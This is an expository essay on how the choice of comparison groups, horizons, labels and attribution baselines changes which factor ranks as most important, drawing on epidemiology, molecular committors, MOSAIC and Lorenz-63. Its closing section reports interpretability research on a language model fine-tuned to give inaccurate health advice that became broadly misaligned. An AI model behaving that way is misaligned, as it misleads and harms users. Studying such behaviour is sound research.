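In Sackett's own example, a factor predicts entry into a state but barely distinguishes people already in it. In the Framingham heart study, men whose cholesterol was in the top quarter at the first examination had 2.40 times the odds of developing coronary heart disease by the sixth. Comparing men with and without the disease at the sixth examination, using cholesterol measured at that point, gave an odds ratio of only 1.16. Deaths did not explain the gap, since the pattern was similar among survivors alone. The investigators suggested that patients had become more careful about their diet. Being in a state can change the factor that led to it, and a state contrast measures the factor only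 after that change.

A transition contrast corresponds to what Pearce calls an incidence case–control study, in which the cases are new and the controls come from the same population. He shows that the result still depends on how the controls are chosen. In an invented cohort of 20,000 people followed for ten years, the same cases and exposure give an odds ratio of 2.11 if the controls are people who never fell ill, 1.90 if they are drawn from everyone at the start, and 2.00 if they are drawn continuously during the study. In the barrier example, the odds that the barrier is low are 19 to 1 before a switch. The odds ratio is 23 if those moments are compared with moments without a switch, as in the definition above, and 19 if they are compared with all moments in the well. The second value is exactly 0.19/0.01. The same change of comparison lowers d from 1.30 to 1.17. A report of a transition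 contrast should therefore state where the comparison moments came from.

### The committor

Chemical physicists call a quantity that can distinguish a system's stable states an order parameter, and one that accurately captures the progress of a transition between two of them a reaction coordinate (Rogal, 2021, *Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*). A quantity can distinguish the states perfectly but still be a poor measure of the transition's progress.

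The standard for judging a reaction coordinate is the committor, p_B(r). It is the probability that a system starting from configuration r, a particular arrangement of its atoms, reaches state B before state A. Its value is close to 0 near A and close to 1 near B. Configurations where it equals 0.5 form the transition state, from which the system is equally likely to reach either state first.

A walker on five positions, numbered 0 to 4, makes a simple case. Position 0 is state A, position 4 is state B, and a fair coin decides each step. At any position in between, the committor is the average of its values at the two neighbours:

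p(x) = ½ p(x − 1) + ½ p(x + 1)

With p(0) = 0 and p(4) = 1, the solution is 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1. Nobody can solve the equation by hand for a molecule, so researchers run many short simulations from the same configuration, each with random atomic velocities, and count how many reach B first.

Unlike a transition contrast, the committor has no fixed horizon, since each run lasts until the system reaches one state or the other. From position 3, the walker reaches B within one step with probability ½, within three steps with probability ⅝, and before A with probability ¾. Both quantities depend on what happens next, not on how well a factor separates the two states at rest.

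Rogal uses two energy landscapes, each with coordinates q₁ and q₂, to show the danger of relying on an order parameter. Projected onto q₁, both have the same energy profile, with a peak halfway between A and B. In the first landscape, configurations at the peak are about equally likely to go to A or B. In the second, those with a small q₂ will fall back to A and those with a large q₂ will go on to B, so the peak isn't a transition state. A researcher can detect this difference by computing committor values for configurations at the peak. The values cluster tightly around 0.5 if q₁ is a good reaction coordinate, but in the second landscape they cluster near 0 and 1.

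In real systems, a quantity that distinguishes two states may not fully describe how the system moves between them. The distance between a pair of ions in water shows whether they are together or apart, but it doesn't fully describe how they separate, because the surrounding water also takes part. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on sodium chloride in which the important additions were the density of water between the ions and the number of water molecules bridging them. Rogal's own example is molten nickel, which solidifies into a crystal with a face-centred cubic structure. The total number of solid atoms tracks this process much better than the more obvious measure, the number of atoms in the cubic arrangement, because the liquid first forms a precursor from which the crystal then emerges. Counting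 only the atoms in the cubic arrangement misses that step and makes the energy barrier look much too low.

### A small molecule with a hidden third angle

The best-known case is alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule that researchers use as a test system. Chemists usually describe its shape by two dihedral angles, φ and ψ, which measure rotation about bonds in its backbone. In a vacuum the molecule has two stable shapes, called states A and B. In one common definition, φ lies between −150° and 30° in state A and between 30° and 130° in state B, while ψ is positive in A and negative in B. Either angle alone distinguishes the two states.

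Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000), in *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, tested whether the two angles also describe the transition. On a map of φ against ψ, the free energy has a saddle, a pass between the two valleys, where one would expect the transition state. As Mori and colleagues recount, the committors of configurations sampled near the saddle were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 instead of peaking at 0.5. So of two molecules with nearly the same φ and ψ, one could be almost certain to go on and the other almost certain to turn back. The peak at 0.5 appeared only when the researchers included a third dihedral angle, θ, which is next to φ in the backbone.

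Finding θ had required physical intuition and trial and error. Ma and Dinner automated the search in *Automatic method for identifying reaction coordinates in complex systems* (2005), using a genetic algorithm to select combinations of distances, bond angles and dihedral angles. A neural network predicted the committor from each combination, and the combinations with the smallest errors were kept for the next round. This search also found θ.

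Kikutsuji, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining reaction coordinates of alanine dipeptide isomerization obtained from deep neural networks*, asked which inputs such a network relies on. They used 2,000 configurations from the region around the saddle and started 100 simulations from each, every one lasting a trillionth of a second (1 picosecond), to estimate its committor. The inputs were the sines and cosines of all 45 dihedral angles in the molecule, 90 numbers in total. They trained a deep network with about 360,000 parameters and, for comparison, a linear model with 91. Both models compute a single number q from the inputs and convert it to a probability:

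p_B = (1 + tanh q) / 2

Equivalently, the log-odds of reaching B first are 2q. So in the linear model, each input adds its own amount to the log-odds, much as each standard deviation of a factor does in a transition contrast.

Kikutsuji and colleagues used two attribution methods to explain the deep network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one data point. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. They applied both methods to 30 configurations from each of three ranges of the committor and averaged the size of each input's contribution.

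| Committor range | sin φ (LIME / SHAP) | sin θ (LIME / SHAP) | Top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 (towards A) | 0.156 / 0.112 | 0.134 / 0.059 | sin φ |
| 0.49 to 0.51 (transition state) | 0.104 / 0.085 | 0.127 / 0.112 | sin θ |
| Above 0.9 (towards B) | 0.162 / 0.131 | 0.095 / 0.068 | sin φ |

With both methods, the top input changes from φ to θ at the transition state. Kikutsuji and colleagues explain that φ must change a lot for the molecule to move between states, so it dominates near either state. On a map of φ against θ, the line where the committor equals 0.5 is tilted, so near that line a change in θ has more influence on which side the molecule ends up on. The linear model can't show this change in the top input because it gives each input one coefficient for the whole process. It ranked sin φ first at 0.684, just ahead of sin θ at 0.653.

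No input based on ψ reached the top five in any range, although the sign of ψ is enough to tell A from B. This separates the order parameter from the reaction coordinate about as clearly as one could expect in a real molecule. But the comparison isn't quite a transition contrast, because all 2,000 configurations came from the region around the saddle. "Towards A" therefore means a molecule that is already partway across and will probably fall back, and the ranking gives little information about a molecule resting in A. The change at the top of the ranking is also a matter of degree, since LIME already ranked θ second in the first range, and φ remained among the top three at the transition state.

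The ranking also depends on which candidate variables the researchers include. Rogal notes that if none of them captures an important motion, the analysis will miss it. *Unveiling interatomic distances influencing the reaction coordinates in alanine dipeptide isomerization* (2024) repeated the LIME and SHAP analysis for five networks with different combinations of dihedral angles, distances and bond angles. According to Mori and colleagues, particular distances between atoms can describe the same transition. The angles and distances describe the same geometry, so at least two lists of top factors are equally valid.

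Some researchers go further and replace the network with a formula. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* treats a twisting reaction in the negatively charged form of p-coumaric acid, using 7,479 simulated paths between its two states. It gives the log-odds as

(cos θ₃ − 2.52 cos θ₁ − cos θ₄) / 0.30

where the θs are dihedral angles of that molecule. Here a reader can see at once that the cosine of θ₁ counts two and a half times as much as either of the others.

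### How the horizon changes the answer

Changing the horizon of a transition contrast changes its groups, so its top factor can change too. Adding a second factor, the depth of the particle's well, to the barrier example shows how. The barrier is still low half the time, but now it is redrawn at random every 50 frames. The well is either shallow or deep, each in half of the moments studied, and stays that way. In each block of 50 frames, the chance of leaving is 0.15 from a shallow well and 0.05 from a deep one, averaged over the barrier. A low barrier multiplies these chances by 1.9 and a high one by 0.1, so the averages over the two wells are still the original 0.19 and 0.01. The table gives the size of d when both factors are measured at the start of a block and the two groups have equal weight.

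| Horizon | d of barrier | d of well depth | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frames | 1.30 | 0.59 | Barrier |
| 100 frames | 0.54 | 0.63 | Well depth |
| 500 frames | 0.12 | 0.93 | Well depth |

The barrier's present height strongly affects the next 50 frames but has no effect after that, so a longer horizon dilutes its effect. Well depth has a weaker effect, but it accumulates. Doubling the horizon changes which factor ranks first, even though the particle, the landscape and the measurements are the same.

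Very short and very long horizons cause their own problems. With a horizon of one or two frames, the particle has usually begun to climb the barrier already, so the top factor will be its position, which is part of the switch and no use as a warning. Very few moments fall that close to a switch, so the scores are also noisy. With a very long horizon, almost every moment precedes a switch, which leaves very few moments for comparison.

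Wang, Ribeiro and Tiwary (2019), in *Past–future information bottleneck for sampling molecular reaction coordinate*, tried to use the data to choose how far ahead to predict. Their method looks for the weighted sum of candidate variables that best predicts a molecule's configuration a time Δt later. They increased Δt step by step until the weights stopped changing. For alanine dipeptide, the weights levelled off at a Δt of less than 2 picoseconds. For a larger problem, the escape of a benzene molecule from a protein, the weights of 11 candidate variables also shifted with Δt before settling, and Wang and colleagues again used 2 picoseconds.

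A plateau is reassuring, because the ranking then doesn't depend on a fine choice of horizon. It doesn't show that the factors predict a switch. In alanine dipeptide, the molecule leaves its deeper valley only about 5 or 6 times per microsecond, so the typical wait is some 90,000 times longer than Δt. Wang and colleagues found the plateau in a first short simulation, before the molecule had escaped from its starting state, and the weights shifted again as further rounds explored more of the landscape. They acknowledge that biomolecules probably have a hierarchy of time scales, with different delays relevant to different details. Their final coordinate for alanine dipeptide was

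0.02 cos φ + 0.97 sin φ − 0.25 cos ψ − 0.02 sin ψ

which rightly gives φ far more weight than ψ. It can't contain θ, because θ was not among the four candidates.

### Prediction is not yet causation

A factor can rank highest in a transition contrast without influencing the switch, like van Fraassen's barometer. A gauge showing the barrier's height would have the same d of 1.3 as the barrier itself, but moving its needle to "low" would not help the particle cross the barrier.

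Sackett gives a medical example of a factor that came before an outcome and predicted it, but probably didn't cause it. Of 66 heart attack survivors who took part in a graduated exercise programme, 7 had another heart attack, against 18 of 64 who didn't take part, an odds ratio of 0.30. This comparison has the form of a transition contrast, because everyone began in the same condition and some went on to have a second attack. But when researchers randomly assigned survivors to endurance training or light recreation, 28 of 387 in the training group had another attack, against 21 of 366 in the recreation group. The odds ratio was 1.28, which gave no evidence that the training prevented attacks. Sackett attributes the earlier result to membership bias, because people who belong to a group such as joggers may be healthier than average to begin with.

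Although MOSAIC's full name includes the word "causal", Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they observe the regime label and condition on it, and that it is not an intervention. Bayes' rule has the same limit. It turns the frequencies in a recording into odds for that recording, which cannot be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the factor.

Measuring the committor is closer to an experiment. The researcher places the molecule in a chosen configuration, draws the velocities at random and watches the outcome, so differences in the committor are effects of the starting configuration as a whole. But Kikutsuji and colleagues' network learned from configurations in which the angles varied together because of the molecule's physics, and attribution describes how the network uses those angles, which may differ from how each one affects the outcome. To test θ, a researcher could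 rotate it in the simulation, hold the other angles as steady as the geometry allows, and measure the committor again.

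## Experiments on physical systems under different labels

The barrier calculation above used invented probabilities. Fan and colleagues made the same comparison in a simulated double well, where they knew the true factors and could check which ones their method, MOSAIC, recovered under each set of labels. Changing the labels changed which true factor differed most, but it is much less clear that the trained model recovered that factor.

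### How MOSAIC finds and names factors

MOSAIC stands for "Module discovery via Sparse Additive Identifiable Causal learning", and its training has two stages. In stage 1, the researchers train a VAE whose decoder is an ordinary neural network. Training minimises

reconstruction error + 0.002 · KL(encoder output ‖ standard normal) + 0.02 · KL(encoder output ‖ prediction from the past and the regime label)

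The middle term stops the latents from growing too large. The last term is needed because many sets of latents can rebuild the same observations equally well, such as a set of factors and mixtures of those factors. Fan and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about latents that change over time. If each latent's changes depend on the past and the label in sufficiently varied ways, only one set of latents fits the data, apart from their order and invertible changes to each one. This is why MOSAIC uses the labels in training as well as in the ranking.

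In stage 2, the researchers freeze the encoder and replace the decoder with a sum of small networks, one for each latent:

rebuilt observations = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + constant

Each small network receives a single latent, so a researcher can read off which observed variables that latent affects. After scaling every latent to a standard deviation of 1, Fan and colleagues define the influence of latent j on observed variable i as

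influence = |fⱼ(+1) − fⱼ(−1)|, taken at variable i

This is how far the variable moves as the latent goes from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

Stage 2 also penalises the entropy of each latent's influence. With 30 observed variables, the entropy is 0 if a latent affects only one of them and log 30, about 3.4, if it affects them all equally, so training favours latents that affect only a few. This makes the latents easier to name. However, a sum of separate networks can't represent an effect that depends on two latents jointly, and the formula above gives a symmetric effect such as z² an influence of zero.

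### The double-well benchmark

The simulation has six true factors and 30 observed variables. Most of the variables are increasing, usually curved functions of one factor, such as tanh(5z) or z³/4, plus noise. Three variables depend on two factors each, and three are pure noise.

| True factor | Variables it drives alone | Variables it shares | Differs between the wells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 1, with right-well depth | Yes |
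| Left-well depth | 3 | 1, with barrier height | Yes |
| Right-well depth | 4 | 1, with position | Yes |
| Barrier height | 4 | 1, with left-well depth | No |
| Extra factor 1 | 4 | 1, with extra factor 2 | No |
| Extra factor 2 | 5 | 1, with extra factor 1 | No |

Position obviously differs between the wells. The well depths could differ because a particle stays longer in a deep well, just as slow recoverers are over-represented among the sick. But Fan and colleagues describe the simulation as having "regime-dependent coupling", so the depths may behave differently in the two wells by design.

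The main experiment uses 420,000 frames, half from each well, and a model with 12 latents. Fan and colleagues grade the model on three measures. One is factor correlation. They pair each true factor with a different latent to make the correlations as high as possible overall, drop any pair that correlates below 0.5, and average the rest. An average calculated this way could never fall below 0.5, yet they report 0.304 for a competing method, so the actual calculation must differ somewhat. Another measure counts how many of the three latents with the highest d match a factor that truly differs between the groups.

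Support recovery measures whether those three latents influence the right observed variables. For each latent, the researchers find the three variables that it influences most and compute the share of them that its matching factor drives. A latent scores zero if it matches no factor that differs between the groups, or if its top three variables receive less than half of its total influence. The final score is the average over the three latents.

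With labels for the two wells, MOSAIC averaged a factor correlation of 0.912 and a support recovery of 0.978 over five training runs, and its top three latents matched the three correct factors every time. An earlier method, TDRL, which also models how latents change over time but keeps an ordinary decoder, reached a factor correlation of 0.850. Its support recovery was zero because each latent spread its influence over many variables. Without the rule about concentrated influence, that score would have been 0.519.

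None of these measures records which of the three latents ranked first, so they can show that the shortlist is right but not that the top factor is.

### Labels for an upcoming crossing

In an appendix, Fan and colleagues relabelled the data for the transition contrast described earlier, using moments in the left well and a horizon of 50 frames.

Among the true factors, barrier height, which did not differ between the wells, now had the highest d, and the depth of the right well no longer differed. This makes physical sense because the left well's depth and the barrier's height determine how far the particle has to climb to leave the left well. Fan and colleagues calculated these scores directly from the simulation's known factors, without a trained model, so they are the paper's clearest evidence that different labels for one system can give different top factors, although they cover only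 one horizon.

The researchers also retrained MOSAIC with the crossing labels, with poor results. Label accuracy in the table is the share of labels that a simple logistic model predicts correctly from the latents.

| Training run | Label accuracy | Factor correlation | Correct factors in the top three | Support recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.528 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.609 | 2 | 0.067 |
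| 3 | 0.936 | 0.559 | 1 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.923 | 0.565 | 1 | 0.022 |

Fan and colleagues nevertheless write that MOSAIC returns "a different (and correct) regime-associated factor in each case". The table doesn't support this, and they don't say which factors they counted as correct under the crossing labels. If they updated the list to include barrier height, then all of the top three latents were wrong in the first run. If they kept the list from the well labels, even a latent that tracked barrier height perfectly would have counted as a mistake, so the scores can't show whether MOSAIC found one. Either way, the statement is true of the simulation's factors but unproven for the trained model.

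### Was the signal really invisible?

Fan and colleagues call the drop "physically expected". They argue that the label depends on the future, while MOSAIC's temporal prior uses only the past, so the model can't predict a crossing before it appears in the observations.

This explanation doesn't fit their benchmark. Barrier height alone drives four observed variables and helps drive a fifth, so its present value is visible in the present data. It also has the highest d between the two groups, so its values already differ before a crossing. Only the label requires knowledge of the future, and the researchers supply it during training.

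Fan and colleagues also conclude that MOSAIC finds factors whose distributions differ between the chosen groups, "not factors that predict future regime transitions". By Bayes' rule, the two kinds of factor are the same when the labels mark upcoming crossings. Elsewhere in the paper, they themselves recommend comparing stable moments with pre-transition ones for studying how a system leaves a state.

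The label accuracy of 0.923 may be further evidence that the latents contained a usable signal, but it is hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues do not state the sizes of the two groups. If the groups were equally large, guessing would give 0.5, and a single normally distributed factor would need a d of about 2.85 to reach 0.923. If 92% of the moments were stable, a model that always predicted "stable" would be almost as accurate. Even a real signal could come from the particle's position, since a particle that has started to climb is easy to recognise.

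### Too few crossings?

Too little data could explain the poor recovery at least as well. Fan and colleagues do not say how many frames or crossings the relabelled data contained. Each crossing adds at most 50 frames to the pre-crossing group, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so even a long recording may contain few independent examples.

In another experiment, they tested the effect of having less data by training MOSAIC with the original well labels on smaller and smaller samples, keeping only every k-th frame of the simulation.

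| Labels | Frames | Label accuracy | Factor correlation | Support recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 150 | 0.938 | 0.558 | 0.022 |
| Well | 750 | 0.998 | 0.561 | 0.044 |
| Well | 7,500 | 1.000 | 0.688 | 0.089 |
| Well | 15,000 | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.503 |
| Well | 150,000 | 1.000 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| Crossing | not stated | 0.923 | 0.565 | 0.022 |

The crossing labels gave almost the same results as the well labels with 150 frames, so MOSAIC can score this low even when the task doesn't require predicting the future. The similarity doesn't prove that the relabelled data were that scarce, and thinning a recording also widens the gaps between frames, which may itself harm the temporal prior. A hundred crossings would supply at most 5,000 pre-crossing frames, or 10,000 frames with equal groups. With well labels, support recovery was still only 0.089 at 7,500 frames.

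The relabelling also restricted the data to one well, where the particle's position varies much less, and this tends to lower any correlation with position. It may have made the labels less useful for identifying the latents too. Stage 1 requires the latents' behaviour to vary with the past and the label, so the crossing labels do little to identify factors that behave the same way before a crossing as at other times.

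Two controls could have separated some of these explanations, but Fan and colleagues report neither. The encoder trained on well labels recovered the true factors accurately, so they could have kept it and ranked its 12 latents again with the crossing labels. If the latent for barrier height had then come first, the new comparison would have worked and the problem would have been the retraining. They could also have trained an encoder on well labels with the same number of frames as the crossing labels provided.

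The size of the drop is also uncertain. The appendix reports a factor correlation of about 0.85 and support recovery of about 0.88 under the well labels, in what it describes as the same setting as the main experiment, where the results are 0.912 and 0.978. A different scoring method may explain part of the mismatch. Under the stated rule, each of the three latents scores 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the lowest possible average above zero is 0.111. The second run's score of 0.067 is impossible under that rule, though it would fit a single latent with one correct variable out of five. A different rule for scoring support would not explain the gap in factor correlation. Recovery under the crossing labels is still far worse than either set of results under the well labels.

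MOSAIC did find an apparent warning sign in another simulation. Fan and colleagues simulated measurements from a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and compared "healthy" with "pre-disruptive" operation. Although they had only 4,600 short windows of data, the top latent pointed to the expected group of variables in all three runs, with a d of about 2. As they describe the simulation, no disruption ever happens in it. Two of the four underlying sources drift upwards in the pre-disruptive cases, so the comparison is closer to a state contrast than its name suggests. The result does show that a temporal prior without access to the future can pick out a factor whose present values have already shifted.

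### An RNA hairpin with two sets of labels

Fan and colleagues also relabelled simulations of a real molecule, a 14-residue strand of RNA that folds back on itself like a hairpin. Eight residues form the paired stem, four form the loop at the tip, and two, called the closing pair, join the stem to the loop. The 28 observed variables are the mean and standard deviation of each residue's distances to the others.

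The first labels depended on the closing pair. The researchers called the pair intact if more than 80% of its original contacts remained and disrupted if fewer than 65% did. They discarded frames between these thresholds, along with 50 frames on each side of a change of label. This comparison of the two states leaves out the transitions between them, so it can't show what happens just before the pair breaks.

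The top latent mostly influenced variables from the loop, which was the leading group in four of five training runs; the stem led in the fifth. The average d was 1.48. Fan and colleagues report that on average 88% of the latent's eight most influenced variables belonged to the loop, compared with 29% expected by chance. The 88% figure also needs some caution. Each run's score is a multiple of one eighth, so the average of five runs must be a multiple of 0.025, and 0.880 is not.

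The labels and the answer arguably come from nearly the same measurements. The contact rule counts any contact with a closing residue, as long as the residues in contact are at least three places apart along the strand. It can therefore count contacts between the closing pair and the loop, and disrupting those contacts would directly affect the loop's distances.

Fan and colleagues report that the top latent factor follows the labels. When they defined the groups by contacts in the outer stem and retrained the model, this factor pointed to the stem instead of the loop. The test uses a realistic molecule, but they also changed the observed variables from 28 distances to 56 torsion angles, which describe rotation about bonds. The change from loop to stem could come from the new labels, the new measurements or the new encoder.

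The angles may even favour the stem. If each residue supplies four angles, the stem accounts for 32 of the 56, or 57%, so a randomly chosen angle would belong to it more often than not. Fan and colleagues don't report how many runs they made with the outer-stem labels or how concentrated the latent's influence was. A convincing test would apply both sets of labels to both sets of measurements. If the labels are responsible, changing them should move the top factor from loop to stem both with distances alone and with angles alone.

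Labels and inputs were more clearly separated in the experiment on the protein HP35. The labels used distances to record whether one helix, H1, was folded, while the model received only 132 angle variables. This makes it less likely that the model merely returned the numbers behind the label. Of the 40 variables that the top latent influenced most, 30 belonged to H1, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The top latent's d was ten times that of the runner-up. The researchers tried only one set of labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether the top factor would change under different labels.

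### Four faults under one label

Fan and colleagues used one label for several conditions in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant and has 52 observed variables. They compared normal operation with a group that combined four faults, which affected the feed ratio, the composition of a feed, reactor cooling and condenser cooling.

The result was hard to interpret. Label accuracy was only 0.729, and the top latent's d averaged 0.743. In all three runs, the variable that this latent influenced most was a feed flow, the main variable for the feed-ratio fault. When the researchers instead averaged influence over groups of variables, the highest average was for the stripper, a later part of the plant where all four faults affect the composition of the product. Its lead over the next group was 7%. Fan and colleagues report that the most influenced variable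 was in the stripper group in all three runs, which conflicts with their description of it as a feed flow.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weak separation to the mixture of faults, which is plausible given how pooling affects d. Suppose all factors have a standard deviation of 1 within each condition, and a factor specific to one fault rises by 2 when that fault occurs. In an equal mixture of four faults, its mean rises by only 0.5 and its variance grows to 1.75, so its d is 0.43. A general factor that rises by 0.6 in every fault has a d of 0.60 and ranks first. An engineer looking for the cause of a particular fault would find the shared symptom instead. Fan and colleagues expect a single-fault label to give a sharper result, but they did not test this.

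Their other applications used one set of labels each, so they give little evidence of how much the results depend on the labels. For the climate data, the label came from the sea-surface temperature in one grid cell, and the top latent covered the equatorial Pacific around it. For the solar wind, the label came from an index of geomagnetic activity, and the top group consisted of geomagnetic variables and related measures of how the wind couples to Earth's magnetic field. These results are sensible, but simpler linear methods identified the same groups.

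### Random errors and automatic labels

Poor labels could also damage a model, so it is useful to compare the crossing labels with wrong ones. The earlier formula for random errors applies only to fixed factors, not to a model that learns its factors from the labels. Fan and colleagues tested the second case by flipping some of the well labels at random and retraining MOSAIC.

| Labels flipped | Factor correlation | Support recovery |
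|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.912 | 0.978 |
| 5% | 0.891 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| 20% | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| 30% | 0.808 | 0.827 |

A model trained on well labels that were wrong 30% of the time recovered far more than one trained on correct labels for upcoming crossings, so random error does not explain the poor results under the crossing labels.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the reported label accuracies. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, even a perfect model would on average match only 70% of them on new data. Fan and colleagues report 73.2%. They may have measured accuracy partly on the data used to fit the logistic model, which would let the model learn some of the random errors. If they did the same with the crossing labels, the 0.923 may be too high as well, especially if those data were scarce.

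They also tried labels assigned by k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by similarity. It divided the double-well observations into two clusters, which matched the wells in 99.5% of frames. When MOSAIC used these clusters as labels, factor correlation was 0.853, about the same as the appendix's figure for the true labels, but support recovery fell from about 0.88 to 0.64. The top three latents were all correct in only one of three runs.

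Oddly, getting 0.5% of the labels wrong did more harm than flipping 5% at random. Fan and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels lie at the boundaries between the regimes. Such errors would depend on the particle's position, so they would partly redefine the groups. But with only three runs and uncertain scoring, other differences between the experiments could also be responsible.

An automatic method can also divide the data differently. CtrlNS learns its own regimes while it learns its latents. On the same double-well data, Fan and colleagues tried nine settings and chose the one whose regimes best matched the wells in validation data. Those regimes identified the wells with an accuracy of 0.539, barely better than guessing, although the latents had a factor correlation of 0.791. They note that the regimes a method discovers need not be the ones a scientist has in mind.

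### Stock returns and stock prices

The form of the measurements can affect which regimes a method discovers. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn regimes and latent variables together, without labels, from the daily prices of 100 American stocks from 2015 to 2025. They fixed the number of regimes at three and the number of latent variables at 11, enough for one per industry sector and one for the whole market.

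They trained it once on log prices and once on log returns, which are the day-to-day changes in the log price:

return on day t = log(price on day t) − log(price on day t − 1)

Given a starting price, anyone can calculate one series from the other, so the two contain nearly the same information. But the model found quite different regimes in each. With returns, it switched often between low, medium and high volatility, and it identified a long high-volatility period at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020. With prices, the regimes lasted much longer and roughly separated rising markets from flat or falling ones.

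The latents changed as well. With returns, several of them affected the same sector and others had very little effect. With prices, one latent corresponded to real estate, two to health care and two to the market in general, though technology and industrial stocks remained spread over several latents.

Someone who asked which factor separates the market's regimes could therefore be asking about volatility with one model and market direction with the other, even though they drew neither boundary. However, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues do not rank the factors, and they compare the two models by inspecting plots. They also offer another reason for the clearer latents. Under their theory, latents can be separated only if the relative amounts of noise in them change between regimes, and taking returns tends to even out those amounts. The two sets of latents may therefore differ partly because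 one model identified them better, not just because the regimes differ.

In a separate application, they used discovered regimes to divide satellite measurements of African vegetation by season and compared the vegetation with an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Over the whole year, the strongest correlation was 0.38, with vegetation following the index by 80 days. In the regime from March to May, it was 0.49 with a delay of 208 days, and from October to February it was 0.53 with a delay of 80 days. Pooling the seasons may have hidden these differences. But high values are also more likely to occur by chance, because each figure is the strongest of 160 correlations (ten components of the vegetation data at 16 possible delays) and each season has fewer observations than the full year.

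### One network with two baselines

The experiments with MOSAIC and the stock data all involved retraining, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the comparison. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* by keeping one trained network and one attribution method and changing only the baseline.

Their network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that became a classic example of chaos. Its state has three variables, which follow the equations

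dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape, circling one lobe for a while before crossing to the other. The network receives x, y and z and predicts their values 0.25 time units later. Its predictions explain 99.99% of the variance in test data.

Higgs and colleagues explained its forecasts with Integrated Gradients. At each point on the butterfly, they summed the absolute credit each input received for the three outputs, then mapped this importance for each input. With the system's average state as the baseline, the two lobes looked roughly alike. With a baseline at the far left of the left lobe, importance was close to zero near that point and grew towards the centre and the right lobe. The maps now explained why a forecast differs from the one for an extreme state on the left, rather than from the one for the average state.

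They do not report whether the top input changed, but the term xy in the third equation shows that it can. Along a straight path from the baseline (x′, y′), Integrated Gradients gives x a credit of (x − x′)(y + y′)/2 and y a credit of (y − y′)(x + x′)/2. The credits at x = 10, y = 10 are as follows.

| Baseline (x′, y′) | Change in xy | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
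| (−10, −12) | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| (−12, −10) | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The two inputs receive equal credit when the baseline is zero. With two nearby points on the left as baselines, x receives all the credit in one case and y in the other, although the equation and the point being explained are the same.

Higgs and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, a study by Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) of a network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. To explain why the estimate for 2022 was 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, attribution highlighted the tropics and subtropics, which receive the most sunlight. When the baseline was the average for 1850 to 1880, it highlighted land and the oceans at middle latitudes, where warming accounted for the difference. When the baseline was 2025, a slightly warmer year, every region received little credit. Each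 baseline is reasonable, but a reader who saw only one attribution map could easily mistake it for a general account of which regions affect the network's estimate.

Since the Lorenz equations are known exactly, Higgs and colleagues could also check explanations against the physics. They used three kinds of explanation: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the gradient averaged along a path from a baseline. In each formula, they replaced the network's gradient with the true one from the equations, which gave them three reference answers that did not depend on the network.

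Each kind of explanation agreed best with the reference built from its own formula. Apart from one variant, the sizes of the credits correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The methods also give different answers when applied to the exact equations, so their disagreement can't be explained only by the network learning the physics badly. Higgs and colleagues report no such scores for the left-lobe baseline, so this check doesn't cover the difference between the two maps.

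They also found that accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate explanations. The network's forecasts were worst in the unstable region between the lobes, where small errors grow quickly, but its explanations there were closest to the physical references. On the lobes, where its forecasts were best, its explanations matched those references least. Errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong dependence on x, y and z.

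## Changing the comparison in language models

A trained language model allows the same kind of test as the Lorenz network, because its weights can stay fixed while a researcher changes the comparison. If the SAE also stays fixed, any change in the top latent must come from the new groups or the new score. But many studies, including a detailed one from OpenAI, change the groups and the score at once.

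### Two searches for the latents behind bad behaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had learned during fine-tuning (a round of further training) to give inaccurate health information. Its behavior also got worse outside health advice, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They ranked latents in two ways to find the ones responsible.

The older ranking scores each latent by how much its activation differs between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

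The newer ranking needs only the misaligned model. That model gives misaligned answers only some of the time, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing could sample both a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. They collected 35 such pairs and estimated how much each latent had contributed to the misaligned answer rather than the aligned one.

An exact measurement would reset latent i to its usual level at a prompt token t and check how much less likely the answer becomes:

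ΔL = L(aₜ · dᵢ replaced by ā · dᵢ) − L(original)

Here aₜ is the activation vector at that token, dᵢ is the latent's direction and ā is the average activation over many prompts. L is the log-loss, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. Running the model again for every latent would cost too much, so they used a straight-line approximation:

attribution = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. If a push of one unit along the latent's direction lowers the loss by 0.5, and the latent is 3 units above its average, its attribution is 1.5. A latent with a much steeper gradient gets no credit if it is at its average level. It could have helped to produce the answer, but it didn't. The approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the two levels.

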